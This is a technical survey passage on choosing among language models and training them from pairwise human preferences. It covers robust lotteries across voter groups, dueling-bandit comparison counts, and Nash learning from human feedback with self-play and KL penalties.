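This is also a Blackwell winner, with groups in place of criteria. The target is to win at least half the time in every group, and the distance from that target is the largest shortfall in any group. Khalaf and colleagues add a way to choose how much protection to give. They start from an estimated mix of groups, with share w(k) for group k, and allow up to a share ρ of the population to move between groups. Setting ρ to 0 gives the von Neumann winner of the pooled votes, and 1 allows any mix.

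### The linear program and its guarantees

When any mix is possible, the program is the one for a single table with more inequalities. It maximises t subject to Σ p(a) Mₖ(a,b) ≥ t for every option b and every group k, where Mₖ is the margin matrix of group k. For other values of ρ, it needs extra unknowns μ(b), λ(b) and γ(b,k):

- maximise t
- subject to t ≤ μ(b) + Σ w(k) γ(b,k) − 2ρλ(b) for every option b, summing over the groups
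- with μ(b) + γ(b,k) ≤ Σ p(a) Mₖ(a,b) for every option b and group k
- with −λ(b) ≤ γ(b,k) ≤ λ(b) for every option b and group k
- with Σ p(a) = 1 and p(a) ≥ 0 for every option a.

For each opponent b, μ(b) is the midpoint of the lottery's margins across the groups, γ(b,k) is group k's distance above or below that midpoint, and λ(b) is the largest of these distances. The worst change in the population moves a share ρ from the group with the highest margin to the group with the lowest. These margins are 2λ(b) apart, so the average margin falls by 2ρλ(b). If the group with the highest margin is too small to lose that share, the second inequality allows the program to use a value below that group's true margin.

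The number of unknowns grows with the number of options times the number of groups, so the program is easy to solve for a typical leaderboard. A developer can also add other linear limits, such as a maximum average cost per response.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that robust lotteries keep several advantages of the von Neumann winner. If an option never loses a contest under any allowed mix, choosing it with certainty is a robust lottery. It is the only robust lottery if the option also beats each rival under at least one allowed mix. An option gets no probability if another does better against every opponent under every allowed mix. Adding variants of a model that are no better than the original against any opponent leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged. This matters for leaderboards, where a developer can enter several versions of one model.

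However, robust lotteries are not population-consistent when there are three or more options. Two sets of possible electorates can have the same robust lottery while their combination has a different one. The worst case in the combination may be one that neither set contained. The guarantee for the combination is still at least the weighted average of the two original guarantees.

Another theorem helps to choose ρ when only the group sizes are uncertain. With K groups and n voters sampled at random, a radius of √(K/n) + √((2/n) log(2/δ)) covers the true mix with probability at least 1 − δ. The resulting lottery's margin against any option under the true mix is then at least −4 times the radius. With four groups, about 37,000 votes and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.025, so the lottery wins at least 45 percent of the time against any option. Sampling error in the group sizes therefore justifies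 only a small ρ, whereas setting ρ to 1 is a decision to protect the worst-off group whatever its size.

### One model or four

Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to LMArena, a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. They used 37,109 votes on 23 models, collected between April and July 2025, and grouped the votes by prompt language. English prompts accounted for 26,172 votes, Polish for 4,842, Russian for 3,530 and Chinese for 2,565.

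The von Neumann winner of the pooled votes was a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When any mix of languages was possible, the robust lottery used four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-off group and modestly lowered it in the best-off groups. Khalaf and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate dataset, HUMAINE, with voters grouped by ethnicity.

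Some of the differences between languages may be noise. There are 253 pairs among 23 models, so there are about ten Chinese votes per pair. The pair with the most disagreement was Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Votes on English prompts favoured Claude and votes in the other three languages favoured Gemini, but only 5 Chinese, 10 Russian and 17 Polish votes were between the two. A method that looks for the worst group can easily mistake a few unusual votes for a real difference in taste. The theorem about ρ does not cover this risk because it treats each group's margin matrix as known.

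For the population as a whole, the von Neumann winner's win rate was about 6 points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to compute it. For the robust lottery with ρ = 1, the gap was about 2 points. Spreading probability over several models seems to have made the result less dependent on chance features of the sample.

Even when the differences are real, a robust lottery may not be the best response. In the example with English and Spanish speakers, a developer who can see the language of the prompt could use Model 1 for English and give each model a one-third chance for Spanish. Each group would then get its own von Neumann winner and a win rate of at least 50 percent, instead of 40. A single lottery for everyone makes more sense when the policy has no access to the user's group, or when the developer wants it to respond to all groups in the same way.

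## How many comparisons each target needs

All of these rules start from a table of win rates, which a developer has to estimate from votes. Copeland's rule depends only on who wins each contest, while the von Neumann winner depends on the margins. This difference largely determines how many votes each target needs.

Researchers study this question as the dueling-bandit problem, which Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009. In each round, a learner chooses two options, sees which one a random member of the population prefers, and uses the result to choose the next pair. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. A search engine that learns this way shows every pair to a real user, so the quality of the options shown during learning also matters. Regret is the total loss from showing options that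 fall short of the target.

### Two kinds of regret

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) scores each option by the share of its contests it wins. The regret of a round is twice the best score minus the sum of the scores of the two options compared. Once the learner has found a Copeland winner, it can compare that option with itself without adding regret, though it learns nothing from doing so.

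For the von Neumann winner, Dudík and colleagues measure regret relative to the fixed option that, in hindsight, would have done best against the learner's choices over all the rounds. The regret of a round is that option's average margin over the two options compared. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, no single option can keep beating the learner's choices by a fixed margin.

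The two kinds of regret can favour opposite behaviour. Dudík and colleagues give an example with five options, here called V to Z, and these margins:

| M | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.95 |
| W | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| X | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Y | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.95 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

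Y wins three contests and is the Copeland winner, but the von Neumann winner is a lottery that picks V, W and X with probability one third each and never picks Y. A learner that always shows Y has no Copeland regret, but its von Neumann regret is 0.5 per round because V beats Y by 75 to 25. A learner that draws from the lottery has almost no von Neumann regret per round, but its Copeland regret is 0.5 per round because V, W and X each win two contests out of four instead of three. The von Neumann figure is a margin of votes and the Copeland figure is a share of contests, so a smaller bound on one kind of regret does not mean that target is easier to learn.

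Such conflicts seem rare in practice. In the web-search data of Dudík and colleagues, the von Neumann winner gave positive probability to at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9 percent of the tables.

### Finding a Copeland winner

The simplest way to find a Copeland winner is to compare every pair until each result is clear. With K options and T rounds, this leads to regret of order K² log T. Copeland Confidence Bound, an algorithm by Zoghi and colleagues, reduces the part that grows with T to order K log T, assuming that no contest is tied and that the Copeland winners are few and lose few contests.

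1. Put a confidence interval around each estimated win rate. Its width shrinks as the pair receives more votes.
2. Count how many contests each option could still win if every undecided contest went its way, and pick an option with the highest count.
3. Among the opponents whose contest with that option is undecided, pick the one that looks most likely to beat it.
4. Compare the two and update the intervals.

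The second step is optimistic and the third is pessimistic, so the learner concentrates on promising options and tries to prove that they are not winners. It also keeps a short list of strong opponents for each option. If a Copeland winner loses one contest, as Y does, two clear losses rule out any other option, so the learner can leave that option's other contests undecided.

The full bound also contains a term of order K² that does not grow with T. With 200 options, K log T would not overtake K² until log T exceeded 200, after about 10⁸⁷ rounds. For large problems, Zoghi and colleagues offer a second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, with regret of order K log K log T. It estimates an option's score by drawing random opponents and comparing each with the option until the result is clear. However, it may use many votes on a close contest between two poor options.

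### Why close contests are expensive

Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, proved a lower bound for any algorithm that performs reasonably well on every preference matrix. The learner must rule out every set of misread contests that would make another option the winner. For each such set, the expected numbers of comparisons must satisfy, approximately,

Σ N(a,b) × d(P(a,b), 1/2) ≥ ln T,

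where N(a,b) is the number of times the learner compares a with b. The function d(p, 1/2) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) measures how easily votes with a win rate of p can be told apart from coin flips. Near one half it is about 2(p − 1/2)², so halving a contest's distance from 50 percent quadruples the number of comparisons.

Misjudging a single contest can change the winner. In the example above, Y beats W by 60 to 40. If the learner wrongly concludes that W beats Y, W has three wins and Y has two, so W becomes the only Copeland winner. The table shows how many comparisons the bound requires for one such contest over a million rounds.

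| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 168 |
| 60% | 686 |
| 55% | 2,758 |
| 51% | 69,073 |

Komiyama and colleagues also found an algorithm that matches the lower bound as T grows, though they do not know whether it can run efficiently. A faster version comes close to matching the bound. On random sets of 16 rankers from web-search data, the main term in the theoretical bound for Copeland Confidence Bound was about 1,000 times larger than the optimum, but the gap in actual performance was much smaller. In one ranking experiment, the faster version had less than a third of the regret of its competitors.

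### A shortcut when a Condorcet winner exists

A learner that knows there is a Condorcet winner can find it without deciding all of the winner's contests. Komiyama and colleagues give an example in which one option beats each of three others by 60 to 40, while those three form a cycle with majorities of 90 to 10. The learner only needs to show that each of those three loses to another option, and the contests within the cycle are enough to show this. By the same formula, each of these contests takes about 38 comparisons, compared with 686 for a 60 to 40 contest. If the learner can't assume there is a Condorcet winner, this evidence doesn't rule out that the remaining option loses to all three.

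Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, worked out how many comparisons this shortcut can save. Their algorithm either confirms that the winner beats every other option or finds a clear defeat for each of the others, adapting to whichever takes fewer comparisons. Finding a defeat requires a search, which is shorter when many opponents beat the option easily. They also proved lower bounds that match the number of comparisons their algorithm uses, up to logarithmic factors.

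Suppose the winner beats each of 99 other options by only 51 to 49, and each of those 99 loses to 49 of the others by 90 to 10. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it takes about 990,000 comparisons to confirm that the winner beats every other option, but only about 1,300 to find a clear defeat for each of the others.

### Why the von Neumann winner tolerates errors

A learner can compute a good lottery without knowing who wins the close contests. Let M̂ be a skew-symmetric estimate of the margin matrix M, with every entry within ε of its true value, and let p̂ be a von Neumann winner of M̂.

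1. By definition, p̂ᵀM̂q ≥ 0 for every opposing lottery q.
2. The expected margin is a weighted average of the matrix entries. Replacing M̂ with M changes each entry by at most ε, so it changes the average by at most ε.
3. Therefore p̂ᵀMq ≥ −ε. A win rate is half of one plus the margin, so p̂ wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the time against any option or lottery.

Dudík and colleagues' guarantee has 2ε instead of ε because their estimated matrix may not be skew-symmetric, so the game it defines may slightly favour one player. Replacing each entry with half the difference between it and the entry across the diagonal makes the matrix skew-symmetric without increasing the largest error.

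Suppose a developer has ten options and wants a lottery that wins at least 45 percent of the time against any option, so that ε is 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 1,500 votes on each of the 45 pairs are enough for 95 percent confidence, however close the contests are. By the same inequality, establishing which option wins a 51 to 49 contest would take about 37,500 votes on that pair.

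A small error in the estimated margins can change which options the lottery includes, but it lowers the guaranteed win rate only slightly. If a sample of votes on the running example puts A ahead of C by 51 to 49, the computed lottery gives A all the probability, while the true von Neumann winner mixes all three responses. The estimated margin is wrong by 0.12, so the theorem guarantees a win rate of at least 44 percent. A's actual worst win rate is 45 percent, against C. In the example with five options, misreading Y's narrow win over W as a narrow loss changes the Copeland winner but leaves the lottery over V, W and X unchanged.

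Learning exactly which options belong in the lottery is a different task, and it can take far more votes near a tie. *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits* (2025) studies the related problem of identifying which moves in a nontransitive game are not redundant. Its upper and lower bounds do not match.

### Two learners that spar

Estimating the whole table first treats every pair alike, including pairs of options that nobody would choose. Dudík and colleagues instead analyse sparring, which Nir Ailon and colleagues proposed in 2014. Two copies of the same learning algorithm play against each other. In each round, each copy names an option and a user chooses between the two. The copy whose option wins receives +1 and the other −1.

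Each copy runs Exp4.P, an algorithm whose total reward is almost as high as that of the best fixed policy, even when the opponent keeps changing. Let R be the largest shortfall this guarantee allows, and suppose the first copy scores S points in total, so the second scores −S. Any fixed policy would have scored at most S + R against the second copy's choices and at most −S + R against the first copy's. These add up to at most 2R. Regret is half this sum, so it is at most R, apart from sampling error of the same order. With N policies and a failure probability of δ, the regret is of order √(KT ln(N/δ)).

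Averaging the first copy's lotteries over all rounds gives an approximate von Neumann winner. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The regret bound holds even if an adversary chooses the preferences in each round.

The von Neumann winner is not necessarily harder to learn, even though √T grows faster than log T. The Copeland bounds divide log T by the square of a contest's distance from 50 percent. With a distance of one percentage point and a million rounds, that gives about 138,000, whereas √T is 1,000 and does not depend on the distance.

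### Very large sets of policies

Sparring has to store a weight for every policy, which is impossible if the policies are, say, all decision trees of a certain size. Dudík and colleagues avoid this by first collecting votes on pairs of options chosen at random. For each vote, they record K²r for the chosen pair, where r is the outcome (+1 or −1), and zero for all other pairs. Each ordered pair comes up with probability 1/K², so these records equal the true margins on average. They can then use the same votes to estimate the margin between any two policies.

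The number of votes needed is of order (K²/ε²) ln(N/δ). This grows with the logarithm of N, so going from a million policies to a trillion at most doubles the number of votes. To find the lottery, two simulated players repeatedly choose the policy that would have done best so far, with some random noise added. Each choice is an ordinary classification problem, so existing software can solve it without listing the policies. Dudík and colleagues also give a method based on gradient steps.

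Using less memory makes regret grow with T^(2/3) instead of √T when the learner must perform well while it learns. The first method also calls the classification software up to about K⁶/ε⁴ times, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten options and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion calls, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest unless far fewer calls are enough in practice.

### Faster learning when few options matter

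No algorithm can improve on √T in every game, but some games are easier. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two copies of an algorithm called Tsallis-INF play against each other, their regret has a bound of order c₁ log T + √(c₂T), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. In one version of the bound, c₂ is 2(s − 1) for a preference matrix whose von Neumann winners have at most s options in their support. A mixture of three options therefore gives c₂ = 4, however many options there are in total. The options outside the mixture affect only the log T term, and they add more to it the closer they come to tying with the mixture.

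If there is a Condorcet winner, c₂ is zero and only the log T term remains. In that case the learner's current lottery also approaches the winner, so the learner doesn't need to average over past rounds.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes an earlier algorithm with regret of order √(sT) plus a constant that depends on the game. The algorithm eliminates options that cannot belong to the support, and its guarantee requires a unique von Neumann winner. These bounds are encouraging for the web-search data, where the support almost always had one or three members.

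### When the pairs come from a log

Many preference datasets are collected before training begins, so the learner cannot get more votes on a close contest or any votes on a missing pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, data that cover the best policy well can be enough. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that covering the von Neumann winner is not enough when preferences can take any form.

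The proof uses four responses, here called E, F, G and H. The log contains only E, F and G, which all tie with one another. Two populations would produce exactly this log:

| Contest | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| E against H | Tie | H always wins |
| F against H | H always wins | Tie |
| G against H | G always wins | H always wins |

Choosing E for certain is a von Neumann winner in the first population, and choosing F for certain is one in the second. Both E and F appear in the log, but the learner cannot tell which population it faces, however much of this data it has. Its best strategy is to give F half the probability and G and H a quarter each, which guarantees a win rate of only 37.5 percent.

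The data must therefore also show how the lottery does against its rivals. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites results that, in zero-sum games, covering an equilibrium and every change that one player could make to it is necessary and sufficient. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives a guarantee under a weaker condition, that the data cover a nearly best reply to each policy. The two are compatible if "necessary" means that no weaker condition of the same general kind works for every game.

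A developer can also fit a preference model to the log to fill in missing pairs. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) analyses a method that draws a sample of responses from a language model, has the preference model compare every pair, and solves the linear program for the resulting table. If the sample is large enough, the lottery's win rate against any possible response is at least 1/2 − 1.5εC, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the language model and C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response.

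The factor C appears because the average error can be small even when the errors on rare responses are large, whereas the earlier stability proof limits the error on every pair. If ε is 0.01, the guarantee is empty whenever some possible response has a probability below 3 percent, which is the case for almost any open-ended prompt. Hosseini and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

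## Training a language model toward the von Neumann winner

The linear program for a von Neumann winner needs a row for every option, and a language model can produce too many responses to list. But a language model is already a lottery over responses, so a developer can adjust its probabilities directly until people don't prefer any other model to it. In 2023 Munos and colleagues named this approach Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When two models compete to give the preferred response, each model's equilibrium strategy is a von Neumann winner.

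The target was older, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering it for policies trained on human feedback.

Like RLHF, NLHF has two stages. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The developer can start with a language model prompted to pick the better response, then train it on human votes. In the second stage, the developer trains the policy toward the equilibrium of the game that the preference model defines.

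### The reasons given in 2023 and 2024

Munos and colleagues began by noting that a reward model cannot represent cycles, because it gives each response a single score. A preference model can, because it can learn any table of win rates. They also pointed out that a high average score does not guarantee a high win rate, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one language model always gives a response that scores 1, and another gives a response that scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but with the sharpness η set to 1, the first wins 58 percent of the time.

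Their next argument, about diversity, used three groups of people whose majority preferences among three responses form a cycle. If the groups make up 32, 34 and 34 percent of the population, the von Neumann winner gives the responses probabilities of 32, 34 and 34 percent. RLHF without a KL penalty gives one response every time, and that response changes if the first group grows from 32 to 34 percent and the others shrink to 33. The argument applies only to cycles, because the von Neumann winner also gives all the probability to a response that beats every other by 51 to 49.

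Munos and colleagues also expected a preference model to depend less on which responses the developer compared. A reward model's scores, like Borda scores, reflect the mix of responses in the training data, so a developer who collects new data from an improved model has to refit them. The probability that people prefer one response to another does not depend on that mix, although estimates of it can be poor for kinds of response that were rare in the data.

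Earlier methods trained two competing policies, which is often unstable and requires holding both in memory. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved that one policy is enough. Two copies that start out identical face the same game, because the margin of response *a* over response *b* is the negative of the margin of *b* over *a*. They therefore receive the same ratings, make the same updates and remain identical.

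The von Neumann winner is easy to estimate from sparse data. If two models each produce a response and one person votes for the better one, that vote is an unbiased estimate of the first model's win rate against the second.

### The reasons added later

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved in 2025 that the target of NLHF is the maximal lottery of voting theory. A lottery's expected margin is twice its win rate minus one, so a lottery that maximises the worst-case win rate also maximises the worst-case margin. Decades of results from voting theory therefore apply to NLHF, including those on clones, merged electorates and abstention. Swamy and colleagues had already mentioned merged electorates in 2024, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues made these properties the main argument. Results on average welfare came later still. All of these are good reasons to keep the target, but they are not why Munos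 and colleagues chose it.

The equivalence holds for each prompt separately and, as Halpern and colleagues note, only without a KL penalty. It also assumes that the model's probabilities for one prompt can change without affecting those for another, which is not true of a real network.

### One self-play update

In self-play, the model is its own opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a version of Swamy and colleagues' method in which each update has four steps.

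1. The model produces several responses to the same prompt.
2. The preference model compares every pair.
3. Each response gets a rating equal to its average win rate against the others.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

In the next round, the updated model generates both the responses and the rival responses they are compared with. In the idealised version, the new probability of each response y is proportional to π(y) exp(ηw(y)), where π(y) is its current probability, w(y) is its win rate against the current model, and η is now the step size.

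In the running example, suppose the model starts by giving A, B and C one third each. If we count a response against itself as a tie, their win rates against this mix are 51.7, 53.3 and 45.0 percent. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 33.9, 34.4 and 31.7 percent. B gains the most because it has the highest win rate against the even mix, which is its Borda score. A fixed reward model would keep pushing the policy toward B. Self-play recalculates the win rates against the current mix in every round, and A's win rate exceeds B's once C's share falls below two sevenths.

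Comparing responses in pairs takes more computation than scoring them one at a time. With eight responses per prompt, there are 28 pairs to compare, whereas a reward model needs to produce only eight scores.

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks, not on language models. With three options and three groups of voters in various proportions, self-play found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually chose a single option. When they flipped some of the votes at random, self-play did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many votes, which helps cancel out such errors.

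### Why the final model may miss the target

The guarantee for plain self-play covers the average of all the policies produced during training, but not the last one. In a cycle of three, the last policy actually moves away from the von Neumann winner. We can measure its distance from the winner p\* by the KL divergence, the same measure that the KL penalty uses. One idealised update changes this distance by

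log Σ π(y) exp(ηw(y)) − η Σ p\*(y) w(y).

The second sum is 1/2, because p\* mixes all three options and so ties with every policy. The model's average win rate against itself is also 1/2, so the first term is at least η/2. The distance therefore never shrinks, and it grows unless all three win rates are equal. The model circles p\*, favouring one response after another.

Swamy and colleagues observed this kind of circling in a simulated four-legged robot. They divided the ground into wedges and set the preferences so that stopping in one wedge lost to stopping in the next. During training, the robot's stopping points traced full circles. Their average matched the expected solution, but no single policy did. This is a problem for language models, because storing and sampling from hundreds of old versions takes a lot of storage and computation, and developers usually want to release the final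 one.

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model can stop the circling. Munos and colleagues note that self-play with such a penalty has a guarantee for the final policy, but the speed depends on the smallest positive probability in the reference model, which is minute for long texts. Their own algorithm, Nash-MD, removes this dependence by changing the opponent. If the penalty has strength τ, the opponent's probability for each response is proportional to

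π(y)^(1 − ητ) μ(y)^(ητ),

where μ is the reference model. The update then multiplies these probabilities by exp(ηw(y)), with w(y) now measured against this mixed opponent. Each update shrinks the distance to the target by a fraction ητ, apart from an error of at most 2η². With a suitably decreasing step size, the distance after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates if τ is 0.1 and 8 million if τ is 0.01. The target here is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, which differs from the von Neumann winner.

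A later method stabilises training with optimistic updates, which use the latest change in the ratings to anticipate the next one. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, with these updates, the final policy approaches the original equilibrium without needing a penalty, provided some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition rarely holds for language models, because it fails if the list includes even one response that everyone ranks below another.

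*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses an extragradient method, which takes a trial step, checks how responses do against the resulting policy, and then makes the real update. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues found that this method did not stabilise neural networks in simulated games. For policies whose probabilities depend on shared parameters, as in a real network, their proof that self-play converges requires a strong enough KL penalty. Their method, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the model, and its convergence guarantee holds even when the original penalty is weak.

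| Method | Change to plain self-play | What approaches which target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | The average policy approaches the von Neumann winner |
| Nash-MD | Mixes the opponent with the reference model | The final policy approaches the equilibrium with a KL penalty |
| Optimistic updates | Anticipate the next ratings | The final policy approaches the von Neumann winner, if one includes every response |
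| Nash Prox | Adds a penalty toward a slow-moving copy | The final policy approaches the equilibrium with a KL penalty |

### Ties and the order of presentation

People are often indifferent between two responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that training reaches the maximal lottery if each tie counts as half a win for each response. Suppose 30 of 100 people prefer X, 20 prefer Y and 50 have no preference. X's win rate is then 55 percent and its margin over Y is 0.10. If the developer discards the ties, X wins 60 percent of the remaining votes and its margin doubles to 0.20. Because some pairs produce more ties than others, discarding ties can change the relative size of the margins, and therefore the lottery.

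Annotators often have to choose one response even when they are indifferent. This does no harm if they choose at random, since their choices split evenly on average, but they may tend to pick whichever response comes first. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 30 prefer X, 20 prefer Y and 50 are indifferent. If Y always came first and all the indifferent annotators chose it, Y would appear to win by 70 to 30. Showing each response first half the time brings X's expected share back to 55 percent.

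Random order also limits the error when people with a real preference sometimes pick whichever response comes first. If they do this in a tenth of the votes on every pair, each margin shrinks by 10 percent, but the von Neumann winner stays the same because it depends only on the relative sizes of the margins. The winner can still change if the habit is stronger for some pairs than others.

### What the KL penalty changes

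Developers add a KL penalty because the preference model is usually most accurate on responses like those of the reference model, and because the reference model is often a version they already trust. In NLHF, the penalty applies to both players. Munos and colleagues proved that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, the game can have many when contests tie.

Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives the condition that this equilibrium π must satisfy:

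π(y) is proportional to μ(y) exp(w(y)/τ),

where w(y) is the win rate of y against π itself. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out. In such an equilibrium, players choose better options more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. It becomes a maximal lottery only in the limit as τ approaches zero.

Solving this condition for the running example, with a reference model that gives each response one third, produces these probabilities:

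| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (von Neumann winner) | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| τ = 0.01 | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| τ = 0.1 | 44% | 34% | 22% |

The formula also shows that the trained model loses two properties of the lottery. A Condorcet winner no longer gets all the probability. If 60 percent of people prefer X to Y and the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, X gets only 73 percent when τ is 0.1. A response that everyone considers inferior to another also keeps some probability. If everyone prefers X to Y but the reference model gives Y 99 percent, the trained model still produces Y 40 percent of the time at the same τ.

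The equilibrium is no longer clone-proof either. In the running example with τ = 0.1, B has a probability of 34 percent. If we add an exact copy of B and the reference model gives each of the four responses one quarter, B and its copy together get 47 percent. If they instead share the one third that the reference model gave B before, their total stays at 34 percent. Having many wordings therefore helps an answer only to the extent that they increase its total probability in the reference model.

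Population-consistency still holds if both groups use the same reference model μ and the same τ. If two groups have the same equilibrium π, then in each group the logarithm of π(y)/μ(y) equals the win rate w(y) divided by τ, plus a constant. This relation also holds when w(y) is the average of the two groups' win rates, so the merged group has the same equilibrium.

The guaranteed win rate is also lower. Against any other policy q, the equilibrium policy wins at least 1/2 − τ KL(q ‖ μ) of the time. With τ = 0.01, it wins at least 40 percent of the time against a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is 10, and the bound falls to zero at a divergence of 50.

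The self-play update is the best trade-off between a higher win rate and a penalty for moving away from the current model. Because this penalty is always measured from the latest model, it only limits the size of each step and does not permanently pull the model toward its starting point.

Vojnović separates this choice of reference from the choice of challenger, the policy against which responses are compared, and studies networks of models that observe one another. One example compares a fixed challenger with one that moves with the models, using a moving reference in both cases. A central model has a quarter of the influence and prefers response X by 6 points on its reward scale, while two others share the remaining influence and each prefer Y by 1 point. With a fixed challenger, the size of the rewards matters, so X wins by 1.5 (0.25 × 6) to 0.75 (0.75 × 1). With a moving challenger,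 only win rates matter. The central model can prefer X at most 100 percent of the time, 50 points above even, while the others prefer Y 73 percent of the time, 23 points above even. Weighted by influence, Y wins by 0.17 (0.75 × 0.23) to 0.125 (0.25 × 0.5).

When the challenger changes but each model keeps its own fixed reference, as in NLHF, the models generally settle on different policies. Vojnović proves that any weighted average of these policies is an approximate maximal lottery for preferences weighted in the same way. When the references change too, the models' combined policy, averaged over all rounds, comes within a bounded error of a maximal lottery.

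### The experiment with three colours

In the colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, self-play was the game-theoretic method that chose blue, the Condorcet winner. The researchers also tested self-play on a population whose majorities form a cycle. They generated 2,048 comparisons, each by drawing a pair of colours and a voter at random. They trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, one with RLHF and the other with self-play, both without a KL penalty.

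With the cyclic rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time. RLHF produced green almost every time, although two of the three people prefer blue to green.

The experiment shows that the training can find a known lottery over three one-word answers, but this is a very easy case. During self-play, the researchers took each pair's win rate directly from the data rather than from a learned preference model, and counted any answer outside the three colours as a loss. To make sure the model kept trying every colour, they filled a tenth of each batch with equal numbers of the three, which is possible only when the good answers are known in advance.

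The even split in the cycle is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers gave the self-play model a bonus for varied answers, which pushes it toward one third each whatever the preferences are. The bonus does not fully explain the result, since the model still chose blue when blue was the Condorcet winner. A cycle with unequal margins would have been a better test, because the correct lottery would not be an even split. Swamy and colleagues ran such tests with unequal groups, but without a language model.

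### Comparisons with reward-based training

The first comparison on realistic text came from Munos and colleagues, who trained models to summarise online posts and used the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF model 59.8 percent of the time. It also beat each of the other 12 models in the test, so it was the Condorcet winner. Plain self-play won only 48.9 percent of the time against RLHF. The result depended on how much of the reference model they mixed into the opponent:

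| Weight of the reference model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference model only) | 14.8% |

Munos and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as a contest between the two approaches. The reward model used for RLHF and the preference model used for NLHF may have differed in quality, and the researchers did not tune each method separately. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats the 59.8 percent figure and identifies the harder optimisation problem as NLHF's main drawback.

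Tiapkin and colleagues more recently compared methods on Gemma-3-4B. Their main baseline, online DPO, updates the model directly from fresh comparisons but still assumes that each response has a single score. Nash Prox beat it 53.4 percent of the time, with a 99.9 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. Online IPO, which they show is equivalent to a form of plain self-play, won only 47.2 percent of the time against online DPO. In this test, the game-theoretic approach therefore needed the extra stabilisation to beat the baseline. They left out Nash-MD because it would have taken about 1,000 hours of processor time per configuration, mainly because sampling from the mixed opponent is slow.

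*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. It tests a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024. In each of three rounds, the model writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rates them alongside a response of its own. The model then trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings clearly differ. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the average response length in characters.

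| Model | Before training | DPO on existing data | Direct Nash Optimization | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% | 2,237 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% | 1,375 | 7,506 |

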